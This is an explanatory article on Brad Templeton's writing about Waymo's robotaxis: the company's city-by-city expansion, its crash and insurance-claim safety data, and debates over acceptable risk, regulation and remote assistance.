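# Brad Templeton on Waymo: its growth, its safety record and its rivals

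## Who is Brad Templeton, and how has he followed Waymo's growth?

Brad Templeton, born near Toronto in 1960, is a Canadian software developer and entrepreneur who has written about self-driving cars since 2007. In 1989 he founded ClariNet Communications, an online news publisher and one of the first companies to do business over the internet. From 2000 to 2010 he chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

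In 2010 Templeton joined Google's self-driving car project as a consultant on strategy and technology. The project later became Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo runs robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves, with nobody at the wheel once the service is fully developed. Templeton has covered the company on his blog, Brad Ideas, and in articles for the Forbes site, many of which he reprints on the blog. He usually calls any self-driving car a "robocar".

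He has two ties to his subject. One is the job itself, which included training as a safety driver, the employee who sits in the car, watches the road and takes over if the software errs. Templeton (2020), in *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, put that training eight years back, so around 2012, and recalled a special program in defensive driving and accident avoidance. The other tie is money. A reader of that article asked him to disclose how much Waymo and Google stock he held. He replied that his holdings were his own business and too small to affect his opinion, that he made the disclosure Forbes requires, and that "I invest in things because I think they are good". So his readers know that he has a stake but not how big it is. (The same article urged them to assume the worst of any rival company that kept its crash data private.)

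### How the cars work

A Waymo car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Software combines the sensor data into a model of the surroundings, predicts where other road users will go, and picks a path. It also uses a detailed map of lanes, curbs and traffic signals that the company makes beforehand, so the sensors mostly have to detect what is moving or has changed.

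Because of the map, the car carries passengers only within a set service area. Templeton has never thought this much of a handicap for a taxi. He argued in 2020 that mapping costs far less than building or maintaining the roads, and that a busy service spreads the cost over so many trips that it hardly matters. It would be a bigger problem for a carmaker like Tesla, whose customers expect to drive anywhere. He also wrote then that Waymo's approach doesn't work without a map. In *Robotaxi Timeline*, a later page that tracks each company's progress, he put this less strongly, writing that robotaxi companies can drive without maps, and have to in construction zones, but choose to operate only in defined areas.

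When a car's software can't determine what to do, it requests remote assistance from staff who advise it but don't steer the car. Because they can't take control in an emergency, Templeton gave them little credit for the cars' crash record. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every hundred rides.

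Arguments about the cars' safety use a few more terms. Rider-only miles are those a car drives with no human driver or safety driver in it. The human benchmark is the rate of crashes or claims expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. An at-fault crash is one for which the vehicle is legally to blame, not just one it was involved in. Police often make no formal finding of blame, so researchers also count liability claims, which are demands that an insurer pay for harm its customer is said to have caused. Such claims are only a rough sign of fault.

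### Phoenix, and what counts as open

Google began the project in secret in 2009. In November 2017, Korosec (2017) reported in *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* that about 100 Chrysler minivans were driving around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with no test driver behind the wheel. But when Waymo started charging the public for rides there in December 2018, it put a human back in the driver's seat in case the car malfunctioned, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo Launches Nation's First Commercial Self-Driving Taxi in Arizona*. Most rides stayed that way for nearly two years. Waymo (2020) reported that only 5 to 10 percent of its 2020 rides had been fully driverless, and those went to early riders who had signed nondisclosure agreements.

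On October 8, 2020, Waymo announced that it was opening the driverless service to the public. Templeton, writing later that month, was delighted with the car but unconvinced about the opening. He found Waymo's newly published crash report superb and thought it justified taking the safety drivers out of every vehicle, but Waymo planned to bring safety drivers back once it had fitted the cars with virus barriers.

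Templeton also didn't accept that the service was really public. Members could invite their friends, but Waymo still had to approve each friend. He wrote that a real deployment looks like Uber, where "anybody can download and ride". He granted that this was hard to do, since requests might swamp the company. It's a useful test because riders can check the result themselves, so a company can't fudge it in a press release. It's a little unclear when Waymo's Phoenix service passed this test. Slashdot's *Waymo's Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Now Available To All In San Francisco* quotes a Reuters report that Waymo opened the Phoenix service to everyone without a waitlist in 2020, but Reuters may have meant the October announcement that Templeton was quibbling with.

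His other reservation was about suburban Phoenix, which Waymo had picked because driving there is easy. Waymo's announcement referred to "high-speed roads", but Templeton noted that the cars kept to roads with limits of 45 miles an hour or less. Waymo couldn't simply map downtown San Francisco and put the cars to work there. Downtowns are the prime market for taxis, so he thought a service confined to the suburbs was at a serious disadvantage. He credited Cruise, a rival, with tackling the harder problem first by training in downtown San Francisco.

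### Why cities open one at a time

In the comments under Templeton's 2020 article, someone signing as FKA pressed him for days on why Waymo wasn't launching all over the country if its car was as good as he claimed. FKA supposed that a city costs $100 million to open and earns $20 million a year. A company that funded its expansion from profits would reach four cities in ten years, while one that borrowed $500 million could open six at once. FKA concluded that a company doing neither probably had no business plan or no finished car.

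Templeton answered that Waymo didn't have enough people to prepare every city at once. Someone has to map each new town, learn its peculiar rules of the road, test the car against them, confirm that it is safe and get on good terms with the local government. Waymo would do one city, and the team would then grow, split and move on, until Waymo was preparing two, three or four cities at the same time. Money helped, but some of the work took time "that you can't buy with money".

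FKA disagreed, arguing that locals could do most of this work and that a company that couldn't run its launches in parallel would soon fall behind one that could. Templeton replied that hiring for safety-critical jobs is slow, and slower still when many of the jobs end after the launch. He added that even Uber, which could open in a town with a staff of two, had limits on how fast it could grow.

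For the next few years Waymo expanded about as slowly as Templeton had predicted. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Goes Big In San Francisco* (2024), it opened its service there to "trusted testers" under nondisclosure agreements in August 2021, to employees in March 2022, then to people from a waitlist that grew past 300,000, and to anyone in June 2024. It took 34 months to get from the first outside riders to passing Templeton's test. In late 2022, after the self-driving company Argo AI had shut down and commentators were declaring the field dead, Templeton welcomed in *brad's blog* the wider areas where Waymo and Cruise were carrying the public with nobody else in the vehicle, and ranked the two companies first and second.

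Los Angeles followed after state regulators approved the service in March 2024. By January 2025, according to TidBITS's *Waymo Robotaxis Offer a Glimpse of the Future of Driving*, Waymo covered 315 square miles in Phoenix, 80 in Los Angeles and 55 in San Francisco, all of it on city streets. In his timeline, Templeton doubts that Covid delayed the company much. He thinks most of the time since its first trips with nobody aboard went to the "long tail" of rare road events, each of which the software has to learn to handle and the engineers have to test. Apps, logistics and fleet management took time too.

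Waymo's expansion then sped up. According to its announcements, the company took its first public riders in Dallas and Houston in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone there in August. In Nashville, it went from first public riders in April to open access on June 25. In early July, Waymo was still preparing to send cars out without a specialist at the wheel in San Diego and Tampa, but by October 14 anyone in either city could download the app and ride. In the last week of October, it began adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas, more than half the total area it covered in January 2025.

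Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities at the end of October, with 15 more listed as next. The number is somewhat lower by Templeton's test, since Waymo was still admitting riders gradually in Las Vegas that month. Riders in Austin and Atlanta can book a Waymo only through Uber until January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). That arrangement probably passes his test, because his model of a real deployment was Uber.

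The number of weekly rides is less certain. Waymo reported more than 400,000 in February 2026, and The Peak put the figure at 500,000 a little later, when the company served 11 cities. For the autumn, the only firm figure is for California, where companies must report to the state. Hubbard calculates that Waymo gave roughly 357,000 rides a week there in September. That was a record, but only 8 percent above the April peak, so most of the recent growth has probably come from new cities.

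In 2020, FKA had also asked how many cities Waymo could open with $16 billion, the sum Facebook had raised on going public. Waymo raised exactly that amount in February 2026, when it was serving six metropolitan areas. It said the money would help it reach more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added roughly nine, all in the United States. Templeton's predictions held up fairly well. Launches sped up as the number of teams grew, as he had said they would. Waymo was also well behind its own plan despite having $16 billion, which fits his view that money alone would not set the pace. But the cash and the experienced teams arrived in the same years, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed to the acceleration. FKA's doubts about the business plan also remain unresolved. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some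 smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

### Freeways and airports

Waymo took years to lift the speed limit that Templeton noted in 2020. In January 2024 it let its employees hail driverless cars on the freeways of Phoenix, where a trip from the airport to northern Scottsdale could be 50 percent faster than on surface streets (Waymo, 2024). Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) reported that some paying riders gained access to freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area almost two years later, on November 12, 2025. As in San Francisco, Waymo widened access in steps, but this time it started with employees, then added selected riders, with everyone else to follow. Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months in the middle of 2026. A later Templeton article, *California DMV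 Pulls Waymo From Freeways*, discusses an order from the state's motor vehicle department.

Airports matter to a taxi company because so many people take taxis to them. Getting permission to serve them is as much of an obstacle as the driving, and Templeton described that part of the job as making nice with the local government. Waymo served Phoenix Sky Harbor first. San José's airport authorized service in September 2025, according to Waymo (2025), and curbside service began there with the freeway launch. San Francisco International took longer, starting a pilot program in September 2025 and approving passenger service on January 29, 2026, at first for select riders (San Francisco International Airport, *Waymo Approved to Begin Passenger Service at SFO*, 2026).

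The San Francisco service was also inconvenient at first, because cars picked up and dropped off passengers at the Rental Car Center, a short ride from the terminals on the airport's train. Waymo (2026) promised to serve the terminals at an unspecified later date. A traveler with luggage might well have preferred an ordinary taxi. In Las Vegas, which joined the list in October 2026, the pickup zones are at the terminals.

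### The Ojai and Toronto

For years, nearly every Waymo was a modified Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV. Its intended successor is the Ojai, a Chinese-built electric van that Waymo designed around the passenger, with doors that open like an elevator's, a low step, a flat floor and three large screens. The Ojai is also the first vehicle to carry the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. On August 19, 2026, Waymo opened it to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

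Templeton rode in Waymo's Ojai and wrote about it in two parts. Templeton (2026), in *Waymo's Ojai Is Now Open To Public*, calls it "a comfy ride", then asks whether it will outcompete other robotaxis and what will happen when prices drop. The vehicle's main purpose is to reduce costs, and ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) describes it as the cheaper way to enlarge the fleet. Only about 300 were in commercial service that August. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* says the company aims for its Arizona factory to eventually have the capacity to build tens of thousands of vehicles a year.

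More cars also means more empty ones. In another 2026 article, Templeton addressed the complaint that robotaxis clog the streets by "deadheading", or driving with nobody aboard. Templeton (2026), in *brad's blog*, captions a photo of an empty Waymo on a freeway by saying it is probably on its way to pick somebody up, which is how one car serves many people in a day. That is true of some empty miles, but Hubbard found that 47.9 percent of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before. Miles with no ride assigned, when the car was not on its way to a customer, rose by half. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand over a slow summer, or that cars were getting into position for new territory.

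On October 16, 2026, Waymo announced that it was coming to Toronto, near where Templeton was born. He illustrated his article with a photo of an Ojai, pasting on an Ontario license plate and a maple leaf, and suggested that Waymo might be able to import the van cheaply from China into Canada. Waymo says the Ojai's driving system will let it serve snowier cities, so Toronto's weather is no objection to using the van. But the company is also testing that system in the Hyundai IONIQ 5, so it has an alternative to the Ojai.

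Waymo will begin in Toronto by mapping the streets and testing with specialists at the wheel, and it aims to carry its first riders in 2028, according to BetaKit's *Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto* (2026). Templeton laid out much the same routine for FKA six years earlier, and it still takes about two years in a new country. Waymo may need some of that time to win over residents. Technologists for Democracy, a group of tech workers and advocates worried about privacy, jobs and congestion, has asked officials to pause the rollout and consult residents first.

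## What does he conclude from Waymo's crash and insurance data?

In *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* (October 2020), Templeton concluded from Waymo's first detailed crash report that its cars were already much safer than human drivers. The evidence was limited by today's standards and some of his arithmetic was wrong, but later data mostly support his conclusion.

### The 2020 Phoenix report

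Waymo's 2020 report, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covers 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix with safety drivers aboard and another 65,000 without them. Templeton wrote that the miles went back several years, but according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*, a study of crash data from two countries, the supervised miles all date from 2019.

Waymo counted 47 contacts, including trivial ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. Only 18 of them actually happened. In the other 29 cases a safety driver took over, and Waymo concluded from a simulation that the car would have hit something or been hit if the software had kept driving. Counting these is fair, because otherwise the safety drivers' skill would hide the software's mistakes. But it means almost all the evidence came from supervised cars and a simulator. In the 65,000 unsupervised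 miles there was one contact, when another vehicle hit a slowing Waymo from behind. At the overall rate of one contact per 130,000 miles, you'd expect half a contact over that distance, so those miles are too few to show much on their own.

Waymo expected no injury in 30 of the contacts. The other 17, including eight in which airbags went off, each carried about a 10 percent chance of injury, for a total of 1.7 expected injuries. Templeton estimated that human drivers would have caused about six. He put their total at 40 to 60 events of all kinds, of which 22 to 27 would lead to an insurance claim and 12 to a police report.

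When a reader asked where these numbers came from, he said that Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. They have about 6 million crashes reported to police, 12 million reported to insurers, and perhaps 30 million more that nobody reports. About 3 million people are injured. Scaling those totals down to 6.1 million miles gives roughly his figures. However, he attributed the 40 to 60 events to "a good driver", although the national totals include drunk and distracted drivers. He also listed six "injury crashes", but the calculation gives six injuries, which would come from fewer crashes.

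A third mistake weakened his own case. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so there are fewer crashes per mile than crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo explains this on its safety data page with national figures for 2022, when there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's own crash count should be compared with the second number. Templeton used something like the first, so his benchmark of 12 police-reported crashes for human drivers should have been about 20.

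Even so, 47 contacts is roughly the same as 40 to 60, so whether Waymo was "superhuman" depended on who was to blame. In its report, Waymo attributes nearly all the contacts, including the eight worst, at least partly to somebody else's error. Templeton read the descriptions and thought he might have given Waymo some of the blame in a few cases. In one simulated crash, the car changed lanes into the path of a driver who was overtaking at 30 miles an hour over the limit. He also wondered whether the cars' cautious driving provoked other people's mistakes. Other drivers had rear-ended a Waymo 15 times, and he thought some of them might not have hit a car that drove more like other cars. Waymo told him it had looked for this effect and didn't believe it was significant.

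Templeton also allowed for Phoenix's easy suburban roads. He supposed that crash rates there might be a half or a third of those in tougher places, and thought Waymo's record would still be impressive. His guess about the roads was good. Waymo now estimates the human rate of injury crashes at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. But a lower human crash rate makes his argument depend even more on who was at fault. If people around Chandler crash at half the national rate, they would have had 20 to 30 contacts over the same distance, well below Waymo's 47.

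Human safety drivers avoided 29 contacts that the software wouldn't have. Templeton admitted that the software was not yet as good as they were, but argued that they do nothing but watch for trouble and that a first version needn't match them. That seems reasonable, but it means "superhuman" can only mean better than the average driver. He noted that Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death, so 6.1 million miles were too few to show how Waymo compared on deaths. He argued instead that the risk was low enough to accept.

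### What insurance claims add

In 2020, it was mainly Waymo itself that judged whether it was to blame for a crash. Liability claims give a more independent view, because people who suffer damage or injury usually claim against the insurer of whoever they think caused it. If someone runs into the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light, there will usually be no claim against Waymo.

Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, used such claims to compare Waymo with ordinary motorists. They divided the claims against Waymo by its driverless miles in Phoenix and San Francisco. For the human benchmark, the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, divided claims against private car owners in the same zip codes by their estimated mileage. Waymo says the benchmark drew on more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles.

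Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had three property damage claims, while human drivers would have had about twelve. Its rate was 0.78 claims per million miles, 76 percent lower than the human rate of 3.26. It had no injury claims, compared with a human rate of 1.11 per million miles.

Waymo's record of no injury claims in 3.8 million miles is unlikely to be luck, but it is less impressive than it looks. Human drivers would have had about four claims over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as they are would have had about a 1.5 percent chance of getting none. But by a statistical rule of thumb, seeing no events is compatible with a true average of up to about three. Three claims over that distance would be 0.79 per million miles, only 29 percent below the human rate.

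The human mileage is another weak spot. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cautions that Swiss Re's estimate may be inaccurate. But only a very large error would matter much. If people drove 25 percent farther than Swiss Re assumed, Waymo's property claims would still be 70 percent lower.

The second study, which Templeton covered for Forbes in December 2024, was based on far more miles. According to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), its cars drove 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26. This gives the reductions that Waymo advertises, 88 percent for property damage claims and 92 percent for injury claims.

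Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. One more would have lowered the reduction from 92 percent to 88, and both were still open, so the final count of justified claims might be lower. A count of two injury claims is compatible with a true average as high as seven, and a count of nine property claims with a true average as high as 17. Even at those averages, Waymo would have had 72 percent fewer injury claims and 78 percent fewer property claims than human drivers. The study therefore doesn't show whether the true reduction in injury claims is 80 percent or 95, but it makes a small one very unlikely.

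The gap also remains when Waymo is compared with newer cars. Swiss Re made a separate benchmark from cars of model years 2018 to 2021, many of which can brake automatically or warn of a collision. Compared with those cars, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

Waymo describes this research as a partnership with Swiss Re that began in 2022. Its announcements mention no fee, so there is no good reason to call the studies commissioned, but they weren't an outside audit either. The journal version of the first study, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), has six authors. Gode, Chen and Victor worked for Waymo, and the other three worked for Swiss Re. The three from Waymo also co-wrote the second study, as did Scanlon, who was lead author on the police-report benchmarks that Waymo uses on its own site. Swiss Re has an interest too, since it hopes to insure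 self-driving cars.

### Waymo's own count to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, more than 40 times the distance covered by the data Templeton had. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using reports it must file under federal rules. The human benchmark comes from police reports in the same areas, excludes freeways, and is weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most.

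| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The 95 percent figure again comes from a small count, about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The injury figure compares about 183 crashes with more than a thousand, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the difference, but it depends on an adjustment. By a federal estimate, people fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and still gives 82 percent, so it is probably the most convincing line in the table.

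### Do we really know?

Some researchers remain unpersuaded. Zipper (2026) collected their objections in a January article for Bloomberg, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told him that he hadn't seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that researchers lacked the raw data. Liu also thought it unfair to compare Waymo with people in general, since its cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. The Argument soon published a reply, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, by a writer who disclosed having a wife who works at Google.

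The reply has the better case on the data. Anyone can download Waymo's crash list and mileage, and some people do. Timothy Lee worked through months of crash reports for Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* and put the number of crashes that set off an airbag or injured someone at roughly 60. Lee told The Argument that Waymo was withholding nothing obvious from its crash statistics. He agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but said "no one else has picked up the baton".

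Liu's point about slow streets is partly right. Waymo's benchmark already leaves out human driving on freeways, and city streets can be more dangerous than the national average, so the comparison isn't rigged. But it doesn't measure how safe the cars are on freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles to judge. Templeton raised the same limitation in 2020.

Liu and Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, also objected to pooling data from years of different software. Koopman wanted companies to restart their safety count after each major update. Most of Waymo's record is recent, though that doesn't guarantee that the next update will be safe. The company had driven 127 million miles by September 2025 and drove more than half its total in the next nine months.

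The argument over deaths was more confused. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, observed that Waymo had been present at two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 63.5 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. On that basis Waymo looks worse than people. (Zipper's article at first gave the wrong human death rate, which Bloomberg corrected on January 20.)

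Templeton made a mistake in 2020 because of this same mismatch, which again makes Waymo look worse than it should. The Argument explains it with two cars that each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person. Together they drove 200,000 miles per death, but each drove 100,000 miles per fatal crash. Counted the second way, human drivers have one fatal crash per 56 million miles, so Waymo does slightly better. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles. Waymo didn't clearly cause either fatal crash. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, and a different car then killed the motorcyclist.

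Two events are too few for any of these rates to mean much. Koopman thinks a clear answer will take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo's Trent Victor agrees that there aren't yet enough. So Templeton's caution about deaths still holds. But there are plenty of crashes to count, so the reply in The Argument is right that Zipper went too far in concluding that we don't know whether a robotaxi is less likely to *crash*.

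Zipper also worried that safer cars could still cause more crashes if they led to more driving. If robotaxis are 20 percent safer but increase driving by 30 percent, crashes rise by 4 percent, since 0.8 times 1.3 is 1.04. But Waymo's measured reduction in injury crashes is 82 percent per mile, so its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes went up. Replacing bus and train trips is a more serious concern, because those are already very safe.

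### An outside check

Six months later, in July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, took up the work and published its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from 1,692 federal crash records for several self-driving companies from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They then dropped those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or didn't involve the automation, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

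Next, to deal with unreported crashes, they read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, whereas Waymo raised the human count. They found that 159 crashes met that standard, counting the doubtful ones, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 percent. Human driving in the comparison was spread differently among the cities, but weighting each city by Waymo's mileage only changes the reduction to 67 percent.

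IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco, but a crash rate 4 percent higher than that of human drivers in Austin. The Austin result can be ignored because Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles, when people would have had 1.9. One fewer would have meant a reduction of nearly half. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its own benchmark.

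The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, with 25 crashes where 38 were expected. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain it, and the study's injury figures support this. Around San Francisco, 53 percent of the human crashes in police records involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. Many minor crashes in San Francisco probably never reached the records, which would make human drivers there look better than they are. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76 percent lower than the human rate, close to the reductions of 81 percent in Phoenix and 77 percent in Los Angeles. The human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo mostly drove within the city.

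The study also addresses an objection Koopman had raised with Zipper, that Waymo's injury record benefits from empty cars. Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of the 64 crashes. Only 19 percent of those led to a known or possible injury, compared with 45 percent when someone was in the car. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others did, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 81 percent to roughly 74, so empty cars explain only a small part of it.

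Both IIHS and Waymo compare the cars with the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average doesn't by itself make a car safe, and that you could also compare the car with how well a person is able to drive. Taxi and Uber drivers would be a more natural comparison for a robotaxi, but Waymo says no public source gives their mileage and their crashes across a wide range of outcomes.

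The study also bears on Templeton's old suspicion that cautious robocars make other drivers more likely to run into them. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40 percent less often, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the true difference could be zero. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show a similar pattern, with 48 percent fewer injuries in front-to-rear crashes, compared with 96 percent fewer at intersections. The cars may still sometimes surprise the drivers behind them, but there's no sign that people rear-end them more often than they rear-end human-driven cars.

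## How much risk does he think the public should accept as Waymo expands?

Templeton thinks the public should let robotaxis expand once their risk is acceptably low, without waiting for proof that they are safer than people. He made this argument in *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* in 2020, when Waymo had published data on 6.1 million miles. The research group RAND had estimated in 2016 that proof would take billions of miles.

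Templeton started from the danger of human driving, which kills about 40,000 Americans a year. Nobody doubts that number, so he thought "we would be insane to wait for certainty" about the replacement. Society doesn't require certainty of people either. Motor vehicle departments license teenagers after a half-hour test, knowing that they are riskier than older drivers. Nearly everybody speeds just to save a minute, which he thought endangered other people much more than a Waymo would.

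He also argued that a mistake would do limited harm, because early fleets are small and people would discover fairly quickly if the cars were too dangerous. At Waymo's 2019 pace of about 6 million miles a year, a fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would cause only about one extra death every 13 years. Counting deaths would therefore not reveal the problem quickly, and people would have to notice it in less serious crashes.

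Waymo's size now limits the possible harm much less. In the nine months to June 2026 it drove about 144 million miles, or roughly 190 million a year. At that mileage, a fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would cause two or three extra deaths a year. But Waymo now has the long crash record it lacked in 2020, so an error that large in judging its safety is much less likely.

### What a month's delay costs

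Templeton claimed that each month of delay would eventually lead to 80,000 accidents and over 250 deaths. His reasoning is sound if you grant its premises, though the claim sounds absurd given how small Waymo was in 2020.

Suppose Waymo's share of American trips climbs for years and then levels off at 10 percent. If the company starts a month late and grows in the same way, it reaches every stage a month late. The loss is small at first, but by any date after the service levels off, Waymo will have operated at full size for one month less. In total, a month's delay therefore loses a month of the mature service's benefits, however slowly the service grew.

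Templeton didn't show how he calculated the two totals, but they follow from his other figures. Americans have about 12 million accidents a year that insurers know of, or a million a month, and 10 percent of that is 100,000. Ten percent of the 40,000 annual deaths is 333 a month. If Waymo prevented 80 percent of both, it would avoid 80,000 accidents and 267 deaths a month.

The 80 percent figure looks reasonable for injury crashes, given Waymo's later record, but nobody has enough data to confirm it for deaths. The calculation also assumes that a tenth of trips account for a tenth of the danger. If robotaxi trips were half as long as the average trip and just as dangerous per mile, the savings would be half as large.

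Another premise is that each Waymo trip replaces one that somebody would have driven. But some riders would have taken a bus or stayed at home. The cars also drive empty between riders, which a private car rarely does. By Hubbard's count, nearly half of Waymo's California miles are empty, so the cars drive about 1.9 miles for every mile with a rider. If the empty miles were as risky as the miles with a rider, an 80 percent reduction per mile would become about 62 percent per rider mile. Templeton's monthly totals would then fall to around 62,000 accidents and 205 deaths.

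A delay also probably wouldn't shift growth by exactly its own length. A company that has to wait can still hire, map cities and improve its software, and may grow faster afterward. When Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, it still opened Nashville to everyone in June. That pause was only partial, but it didn't push the whole expansion back by two months. If Waymo were late, another company's robotaxis might also carry some of its riders.

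The premise that worries me least in the arithmetic and most in practice is that no early disaster sets adoption back.

FKA, the persistent reader of the 2020 article, pointed out that removing safety drivers would save Waymo little money and risk "a catastrophic incident that destroys their reputation". Templeton replied that Waymo would learn from deploying and gain a foothold in each town, but this didn't answer FKA's objection.

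By Templeton's own reasoning, the risk of launching early could outweigh the benefit. If launching a month early carried a 5 percent chance of a two-year setback, the expected loss would be 1.2 months, more than the month gained. Cruise had such a setback in 2023. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco that October, and the state suspended its driverless permits on October 24, according to Wolf Street's *Cruise Driverless Vehicles in San Francisco Suspended by California DMV* (2023). But Waymo kept operating and later grew much faster, so the disaster hurt Cruise far more than it hurt robotaxis in general.

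These objections make Templeton's totals too uncertain to use as a forecast, but even half his figure would mean more than 120 deaths for each month of delay. He concluded that it was immoral for Waymo to wait, or for any regulation to stop it.

### Regulators and learner drivers

Templeton had been making a similar case to regulators since December 2015, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published draft rules for robocars. The draft required a licensed driver with a special certificate to watch the car at all times and be ready to take over. That ruled out Google's plan for a car without human controls. The DMV promised rules for such cars later, but gave no date.

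In *California's new DMV regulations may kill the state's robocar lead* (2015), an article for the robotics site Robohub, Templeton objected that the certificate would make robocars hard to rent or borrow, and that drivers would have to answer for the software's traffic violations. His main fear was that the ban on unmanned cars would last, because no official wants to lift a ban and then be blamed when somebody gets hurt. He admitted that robocars would hurt people, but thought they would hurt fewer than human drivers did, and called taking no risk the wrong strategy. He wanted California to let unmanned cars operate if they met safety goals, and to name a date. He had an interest in the outcome, since he was working with Starship, whose delivery robots would have had to stay on the sidewalk.

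His fear proved only partly right. Streetsblog California's *Driverless Cars Are Coming to Silicon Valley* (2018) reported that the DMV had granted Waymo the state's first permit to test without a driver, under rules it had released that spring. So California took less than three years to change course. By then Waymo had been running cars with nobody at the wheel in Arizona for almost a year. That fits Templeton's prediction that companies would start elsewhere, though Waymo also liked Phoenix's easy roads. California didn't lose the industry for long, and Waymo now gives hundreds of thousands of rides there every week.

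In August 2023, San Francisco officials complained that robotaxis didn't follow emergency crews' instructions as promptly as people did. A reader of Templeton's blog accused him of a double standard for excusing this. The reader objected to having to share the road with unreliable software that Templeton didn't hold to one of a road user's most important duties.

Templeton agreed that it was a double standard and defended it. He replied that society tolerates more from student drivers in the hope that they will improve, and that early robotaxi fleets need the same leeway so that engineers can find and correct mistakes. But he added that nobody would tolerate those mistakes in a mature system. He also thought the DMV, which answers to the governor and legislature, should police the cars. He didn't want each town writing its own rules of the road.

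The comparison with student drivers has a weakness, because a software fault can affect thousands of cars and a teenager's bad habit affects only one. The leeway also has to end at some point, and Templeton didn't say when. California has since tightened its rules. Under regulations from April 2026, local emergency officials can order robotaxis to leave an area and stay out during an incident, and a company whose cars don't comply may face suspension, according to Sierra Daily News.

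### Help from overseas

In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of the people who advise the company's cars worked in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey called this "completely unacceptable", according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, which defended the practice. Markey worried that hackers might exploit the connection, and that operators thousands of miles away might act on outdated information.

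Templeton was unimpressed by the outcry. In *Waymo Overseas Human Assist Wasn't Secret, But Is It Secure?* (2026), he wrote that every known self-driving team used remote assistance and that this was no secret, though many people hadn't known the details. He put Waymo's staffing at about one operator for every 40 vehicles. Nobody could drive 40 cars at once, so the ratio is good evidence that the operators aren't secretly driving them.

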